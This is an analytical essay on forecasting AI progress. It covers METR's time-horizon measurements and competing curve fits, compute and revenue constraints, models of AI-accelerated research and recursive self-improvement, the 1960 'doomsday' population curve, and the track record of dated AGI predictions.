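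There is a case for fitting the curves in minutes and a case for fitting them on a logarithmic scale. Fitting in minutes gives more weight to the latest systems, which are surely the most informative about a slowdown that has only just begun. But METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which is a good reason to use a logarithmic scale. Across the 15 estimates, the logistic curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes and METR's exponential about 18. Neither is large compared with the 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

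Ge and colleagues also left out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December 2025. Its horizon on the old tasks was 289 minutes, two thirds longer than the longest in their set. The interval around that estimate was very wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, but their fit depends so heavily on the last few points that including the system would almost certainly have changed it.

### Multiplying two S-curves

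Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that gives a reason for the slowdown. It treats an AI system's time horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and its training in reasoning:

horizon = c · B · (1 + g · R)

B is the quality of the base model and R is the quality of its reasoning. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, while c and g are constants. For systems without reasoning training, R is zero. The researchers estimated that base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from reasoning replaced gains from base models just as the latter were slowing, so the total looked exponential throughout.

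They also proved a theorem about a simplified version. Take k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, and let their inflection points follow one another at equal intervals s, where s is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − s) · σ(x − 2s) · … · σ(x − ks), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Up to time 0, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), to within a factor of 5. From the last inflection point onwards, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it has almost stopped growing. In between it is roughly

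exp(−(s/2) · (k − x/s)²)

This happens because percentage growth rates add when quantities are multiplied. Each curve adds almost 1 to the total growth rate well before its inflection point and almost nothing well after it. With three curves, the total starts at about 3 and falls to 2, then 1, then 0 as the curves flatten one by one. The doubling time rises from 0.23 to 0.35 to 0.69 units of time, and then without limit.

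So the theorem describes growth that keeps slowing, even before the last inflection point, but METR's doubling times became shorter. The full model can reproduce this because of the 1 in the brackets. If g is 100, reasoning at a thousandth of its ceiling raises the horizon by 10%, but reasoning at a tenth of its ceiling multiplies it by 11. A technology that has no effect for years and then starts to multiply everything else can keep growth exponential or speed it up. The theorem doesn't cover this case because all its curves grow from the start.

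The levelling off at the end also comes from an assumption, that the number of curves is fixed, so growth stops once the last one flattens. Ge and colleagues say the real question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, and that only knowledge of the field can answer it. Extrapolating METR's trend means assuming that such breakthroughs will keep coming or that existing technologies can still improve a great deal.

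The researchers' scores for the competing models can't settle the matter. One variant let base models and reasoning each grow exponentially. If reasoning contributes nothing, that variant becomes a simple exponential like METR's, so it could never fit worse if both were fitted the same way. Yet its mean squared error was more than eight times as large, because the researchers had fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks and then measured its error in minutes. They concede that such comparisons are unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

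They offered all this as evidence that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and called continued exponential growth plausible. METR did not fit a logistic curve because early data barely constrain the ceiling. That gives equal reason to distrust the date of 6 June 2025 and an inflection point "far in the future".

### The systems of 2026

The leading systems of mid-2025 had time horizons of about 100 minutes. The inflection point of the simple logistic curve was at about that level. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this implied a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR's next results were well above that ceiling.

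| System | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

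The first four rows are METR's January estimates on the new tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for an early version of Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March, between the two sets of estimates, METR (2026) corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The rows therefore aren't perfectly comparable, but the correction is very small compared with the rise from 3.6 to 16 hours.

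The simple logistic curve therefore failed within months. Even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview is more than twice its ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to judge because it gave nearly the same forecast as METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts were too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 173 minutes in November 2025, it would have reached roughly 6.4 hours by early July. But Mythos Preview, which METR added to its plot in May, already had a lower limit of 8.5 hours on its estimated horizon. The horizon grew at least 4.5-fold in the nine months from GPT-5's release to May, doubling about every four months.

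None of this rules out a later slowdown. The two-part model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, the month after METR's series on these tasks ended.

### Why the plot stops at 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. A system with an independent 50% chance of solving each of the five would solve four or more 19% of the time, and one or none another 19%, so its score on these tasks would often be far from 50%. Trying each task six times helps little, because the attempts at a given task usually all succeed or all fail.

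METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for the winter of 2025–26, had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could solve most of it. To find where a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. Without them, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, and where it crosses depends on the shape METR assumes for the curve. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying of the results for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

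The interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings. That is almost eleven months of progress if the doubling time is four months, or about a year and a half if it is seven. Growth could have stalled or doubled its pace in spring 2026 without METR being able to tell.

A small number of tasks also makes it easier to raise a score without a general improvement. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier set of tasks, found only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading systems. Many were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training machine-learning models, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was working on those skills. One or two more successes would raise the horizon noticeably. The critique doesn't accuse companies of training for the plot, and they have commercial reasons to improve at these skills anyway. But if the horizon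 rises because companies practised this kind of task, that is poor evidence that their systems have improved at other work.

METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A system with a 16-hour time horizon in software may have a one-hour horizon in another field.

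### Is every tenfold increase equally hard?

On METR's plot, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as long as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two steps are equally difficult for AI. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is based on which systems solve it. A task that only the strongest systems solve counts as hard, however long it takes people. They then related this difficulty to the time people need using a flexible curve, whereas METR had assumed a straight line.

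Task difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A system that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little further improvement to do many 30-minute tasks. Getting from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks is much harder.

The two statisticians' curves predicted success better than the straight line did on tasks left out of the fitting. This held for all twelve of their scoring methods, although many of the differences for individual systems were within the margin of error. The horizon estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

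Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend, and one of their results supports METR's plot but changes what it means. Their model also gives each system an ability score, which has no natural unit. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's plot, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption leaves out the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so its plot may track ability better than it tracks time.

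Ability in this sense has been rising along a roughly straight line. Each additional unit of ability multiplies a system's odds of solving any given task by the same factor. The same progress is therefore linear when measured in ability and exponential when measured in the hours people need to do the tasks. The hours matter to anyone who plans to hand tasks over to AI, but "exponential" describes both how human time relates to difficulty and how fast AI is improving.

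That relationship may not hold for longer tasks. If two-day tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than one-day tasks, a minor improvement could make the horizon jump. If they turn out to be far harder, the horizon could stall even while ability keeps rising at the old rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue past the current limit of about 30 hours.

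### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It too is based on item-response theory, but it combines results from many existing tests and doesn't convert ability into human time. Epoch can add new tests as systems master the old ones. But a gain of ten points has no everyday meaning, and a straight line on the index doesn't represent exponential growth in any particular quantity.

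In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic that used the company's own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even the lower end of the interval indicates that progress sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR thinks that AI's help with research explains most of the speedup.

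The data might also contain a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors), Mowshowitz concedes that the data from public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after. He argues that this explanation no longer worked once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. dprkay (2026) replotted the same data in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong comments, and found that a jump at Mythos also fits quite well if the pace afterwards is 1.63 times the old one.

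This difference matters for forecasts. The new pace is about 29 points a year, and the old one was about 15. Suppose the index jumped by 14 points and then kept rising by 15 a year. After one year it would be 29 points higher, the same as if the pace had doubled. After three years it would be 59 points higher, compared with 87 if the pace had doubled. A jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one would give a result in between. With only one year of scores from one company, all three versions remain plausible.

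### Longer tasks and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked the systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

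A likely reason is that companies train their systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A computer can check success in coding and mathematics at once, but nobody can check so quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. These results measure ability at one point in time, so they don't show how fast it is improving. A score of zero useful tests in November 2026 would be consistent with slow progress, or with fast progress that hasn't yet reached the standard METR's staff require.

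OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents completed real OpenAI research tasks on their own in March and October 2026. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from drawing a success curve like METR's through those figures, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
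| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's trend since 2019, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% estimate in the last row is uncertain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in OpenAI's figures, and a difference of a couple of percentage points would change it a lot.

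Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October, the length of tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's plot predict. Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research because they favour clear-cut tasks, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits the first claim. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

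How to correct a forecast for this gap depends on whether the gap is widening. At 50% success, the horizon in OpenAI's work was about 2.2 hours in October, a seventh of the 16 hours that METR had measured on its own tasks in the spring. If that ratio stays the same, real work lags the benchmark by 2.8 doublings, or about 14 months at the October pace, and a forecaster can add that delay. At 80% success, the ratio seems to be changing, and if it is, no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

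## What could slow AI progress down or speed it up?

AI companies have kept METR's time-horizon trend going with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, money and research labour. If these inputs grow more slowly, progress will probably slow too, unless AI takes over enough of the research to make up the difference. Evidence from inside the companies in late 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but it does not yet show whether faster research will produce AI that speeds up research further.

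### The cost of staying on the trend

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared the time horizons of OpenAI's systems with the computing power OpenAI used for research, including both training and experiments. From 2018 to 2025, the two rose along nearly parallel straight lines on a logarithmic scale. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, so OpenAI's research computing must have grown about that fast too.

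Growth at this rate multiplies computing by about 380 in five years. If a company now spends $10 billion a year on research computing, and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, the company would have to spend about $700 billion a year by then to sustain that growth.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach $6.6 trillion in 2031, about a fifth of the current US economy. Physical limits might slow growth sooner. Data centres need power stations and grid connections, and only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. All of these take years to build, however much a company is willing to pay.

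The money comes from customers and investors. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 he had data for. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Combined growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, so it can look faster than exponential even if each company grows at a constant rate.

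Suppose one company earns $20 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Over the next three years, their combined revenue rises from $21 billion to $70 billion, $280 billion and $1,540 billion. The total grows 3.3-fold, then 4-fold, then 5.5-fold, even though neither company's growth rate changes. The acceleration ends once the faster company makes up nearly all of the total, and by then it may be too big to keep growing tenfold.

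Experienced researchers are harder to add than chips. No company can triple their number every year for long, so AI companies increasingly use AI agents for research work. These agents also need computing power. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over a working year. That was 62% more than in September. If use kept rising by 62% a month, the median researcher would use about $780,000 worth a day by October 2027.

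Companies or governments could also slow progress on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Forecasters can't use past growth in computing to predict which side will prevail.

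### What slower growth in computing would do

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower growth in computing would affect the time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also takes computing, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If computing grows at a steady rate, so do the efficiency of the algorithms and the time horizon. If the growth rate of computing halves, the horizon's growth rate soon halves too, and the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

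The three researchers then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In that scenario, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month by 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80% seven years later than the old trend implies.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives on time. One eight doublings away arrives 20 months late, and one twelve doublings away arrives four years late.

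The model implies that, if algorithms stay fixed, time horizons should rise in a straight line as computing increases, when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two groups of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each group, the models differ mainly in size and in the computing used to train them. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for the amount of data each model was trained on. But the largest models did slightly worse than the straight line predicts, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two groups decisive.

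Whitfill and colleagues' most doubtful assumption is that only computing power limits how fast algorithms improve. If so, extra researchers, whether human or AI, would make no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips.

### Growth that feeds on itself

If better AI also speeds up AI research, the simplest description is the equation Toby Ord uses to classify growth:

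dA/dt = c · A^p

Here A is the level of the technology, c is a constant, and p shows how strongly the technology helps to improve itself. The percentage growth rate is c · A^(p−1), so it falls as A rises if p is below 1, because each improvement helps less than the growing difficulty hurts. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite after

1 / ((p − 1) · g)

years, where g is the growth rate at the start. With g at 50% a year, reckoned continuously, a p of 1.1 puts that date 20 years away, and a p of 1.5 puts it 4 years away. The table shows A for a technology that starts at 1.

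| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 9.3 | infinite |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 19 | 33 | 13,360 | 10 trillion | – |

After one year, the technology with a p of 1.1 is only about 1% ahead of the exponential, and few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to detect that difference. Unlike the exponential, though, its curve becomes infinite at a specific date. The equation must fail by then and could fail sooner.

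The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, used equations of this kind in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In his simplest version, knowledge of how to build computers makes computers faster, and faster computers add to that knowledge in proportion. That is the case of p = 1, ordinary exponential growth. He then added the resources that society devotes to computing:

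dW/dt = k · N · W

The growth rate of knowledge is k · N, where k is a constant and N is the resources. Because the resources grow exponentially, the growth rate does too. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth and thought it matched the history of computers, whose power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of the century, and every year by 2005.

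He also considered p above 1 but doubted it, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine if matter and energy are finite. Double exponential growth never becomes infinite, but it would also outgrow any finite supply of matter and energy, though there is no date by which it has to stop.

In Kurzweil's equation, knowledge grows faster than exponentially only because resources (N) keep growing. If resources stopped growing, knowledge would grow exponentially at a constant rate. The equation also implies that doubling resources doubles the growth rate, but the chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep the growth rate constant.

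Kurzweil forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of a human brain's capacity. Nvidia's fastest gaming card that year cost about $1,600 and carried out about 83,000 billion standard calculations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly 1/200 of what he expected. The card is about eight times faster with the less precise numbers that AI systems can use, but even at that speed the forecast was about 25 times too high.

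### The population that was going to become infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* that fitted such a curve to the world's population. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural limits more easily and grow faster. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and arrived at

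population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is the solution of the growth equation for a p of about 2. As the year approaches 2026.87 (Friday, 13 November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and the population approaches infinity.

Although the paper was partly a joke, its curve fit the data well, typically missing the 24 estimates by only 7%. The three calculated that someone in Napoleon's time, using the data then available, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. They gave their own date a margin of five and a half years either way.

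| Year | Population on the curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the forecast seemed too cautious. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the forecast date.

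By then the growth rate had been falling for decades. It had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper. To stay on the curve, growth had to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in the late 1970s and 4% soon after 2000. Actual growth was already below the required rate by the late 1970s, about fifteen years before the population itself fell below the curve. Anyone who compared only the totals would have missed the change, because the fast growth of the 1960s had put the population well above the curve.

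*End of the world in 2026?* shows how easily such a curve can be saved by changing its parameters. Moving the date when it reaches infinity to about 2100 and changing the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17 gives another reasonably good fit. The change in date is more than ten times the original margin of error, which allowed for errors in the data but not for the possibility that growth would stop following the curve.

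*1960* (Scott Alexander, 2019) describes how a singularity was cancelled. More people produced more inventions, and more inventions made it possible to feed more people, until birth rates fell as countries grew richer and inventions no longer led to a faster-growing population. Alexander suggests that AI could restart the process, because a company that can buy AI researchers can turn money into research without waiting for people to be born and educated.

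### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found Anthropic's index rising 1.9 times as fast as before. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On these estimates, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

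METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this by expanding the computing it used for training faster than before. That is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which the pace can double only if the growth rate of computing doubles. The model could still be right if Anthropic greatly expanded the computing it used for experiments, but outsiders can't check this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

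METR itself gave reasons why the speed-up might be smaller than it looks. The speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look bigger (AP, 2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had already warned that test scores may not reflect how much research companies have automated.

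Staff give much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews described by The Indian Express, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR put that figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree with this result, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, an eightfold increase in code is only a 2.7-fold increase in useful programming.

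Google's evidence from the same autumn looks weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. According to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's help. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

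DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points per month before April 2026 and by 0.118 per month afterwards, which is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. The result is consistent with either no speed-up or a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of what METR considers plausible for Anthropic. The two findings therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest. They also come from different companies, and Anthropic may have gained more from its agents.

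At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited advances in recursive self-improvement with speeding up the development of Google's models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The October report instead attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more investment and computing. Kavukcuoglu may have seen newer results, but he published no figures, and he runs a laboratory that competes for customers and researchers, so the October measurements deserve more weight for now.

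If the pace at Anthropic really did double in the past year, the doubling time halved. If growth there also has a p above 1, the doubling time falls in a straight line and would reach zero after one more year. More generally, if the pace rose by a factor of m over the past year, the infinite date is 1/(m − 1) years away, which is six months for METR's high figure of 3 and more than three years for its low figure of 1.3. But if the doubling was a single step, for example because agents became good enough to be useful in late 2025, growth continues at the new rate and there is no infinite date. One year of data can't separate these cases, and it is very little compared with the almost two thousand years of data von Foerster had.

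### Can more AI researchers make up for a lack of chips?

Whether the process can sustain itself depends on how much more efficient AI software becomes each time research effort doubles. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for the same result about 3.5-fold a year. Research computing grew about 3.3-fold a year, so efficiency roughly doubled each time research computing doubled.

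But research also takes labour, and AI can replace researchers more easily than it can replace chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues combine the two:

research effort = labour^s · computing^(1−s)

Here s is labour's share. If s is 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour with the same computing raises research effort only 3.2-fold.

Suppose AI does all the research labour, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The strength of the feedback is then s multiplied by the returns to research. If this product is above 1, p is also above 1, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows with a fixed number of chips, but settles at a faster pace than today's if computing keeps growing at its old rate. The table uses the growth rates above and assumes that human research staff have grown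 by 50% a year.

| Labour's share (s) | Strength of the feedback | Pace of software progress once AI does all the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 1.4 times the old pace |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 3.5 times |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | keeps accelerating |

A small change in s has a very large effect near the bottom of the table. In the first three rows, growth in computing still determines how fast progress is, so halving that growth would also halve the faster rate of progress.

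Nobody has measured s directly, but researchers' answers to two questions give a rough estimate. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If losing 30% of the computing power slows research as much as losing 40% of the staff, s is about 0.41, and the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

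Anthropic's figures don't settle whether progress will keep accelerating. If research moves in proportion to effort, and a 12-fold increase in labour only doubled the pace, s is about 0.28. But people tend to exaggerate how much a new tool helps them. If the staff's true productivity rose threefold and the pace still doubled, s is about 0.63, high enough for progress to keep accelerating. The more Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains, the stronger the case for runaway growth, because a smaller increase in labour would have produced the same speed-up.

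Naam's estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is more sceptical than any in the table. He estimates from current data that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. He still expects very rapid progress, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The formula may overstate how much AI researchers would speed up progress, because it assumes that more labour can always make up for missing computing. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week would still take a week with a million AI researchers. Such limits would make s fall as AI labour became plentiful, which would weaken the feedback. But good researchers also waste less computing. They find bugs before a week-long run instead of after it, and they learn from small experiments what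 others would need large ones to discover. AI researchers that are better at this than people could get far more out of the same chips.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the limits had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version too.

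## How much weight does a dated prediction of an AI breakthrough deserve?

People predict dates for AI breakthroughs even though nobody yet knows whether AI research will speed itself up or be held back by a shortage of chips. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the mental range of a human, had arrived. The same year, a co-founder of Google DeepMind expected it in two to three years, while a panel of outside experts had put a similar milestone around 2050. How much weight these dates deserve depends on how accurate earlier predictions were and on what each speaker means by AGI.

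### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their timeframes were similar. If people say "twenty years" whenever someone asks, we can learn little from their answers about when AI will arrive.

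Experts' predictions also often differed by fifty years, so at least one in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. The predictions did not support the popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's own expected death.

The study became known for finding that experts predict no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet column, and both researchers agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

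| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection makes a group's median date about two decades earlier, and that volunteering a prediction in public, rather than answering a survey, makes it earlier by less than another decade. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them expected human-level AI to take more than forty years, so the field as a whole was less confident than Herbert Simon.

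Most of the 95 dates still lay in the future in 2012, so the study is better evidence that forecasters disagreed than that they were wrong. Its most useful idea is the distinction between grind and insight. People can predict fairly well when a project will finish if it needs only money and hard work, but badly if it needs an idea nobody has had. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They took its age as a sign that a proof was not close. But its age also gave no hint that AI systems would help produce a computer-checked proof in November 2026, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports they did.

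### Forecasts that AI overtook

The best record of scored predictions comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these were about AI. Three concerned scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

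| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so the superforecasters made something closer to one big mistake than four separate ones.

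These forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

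The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The tournament results are therefore little help in deciding whether to trust an optimist or a sceptic about AGI.

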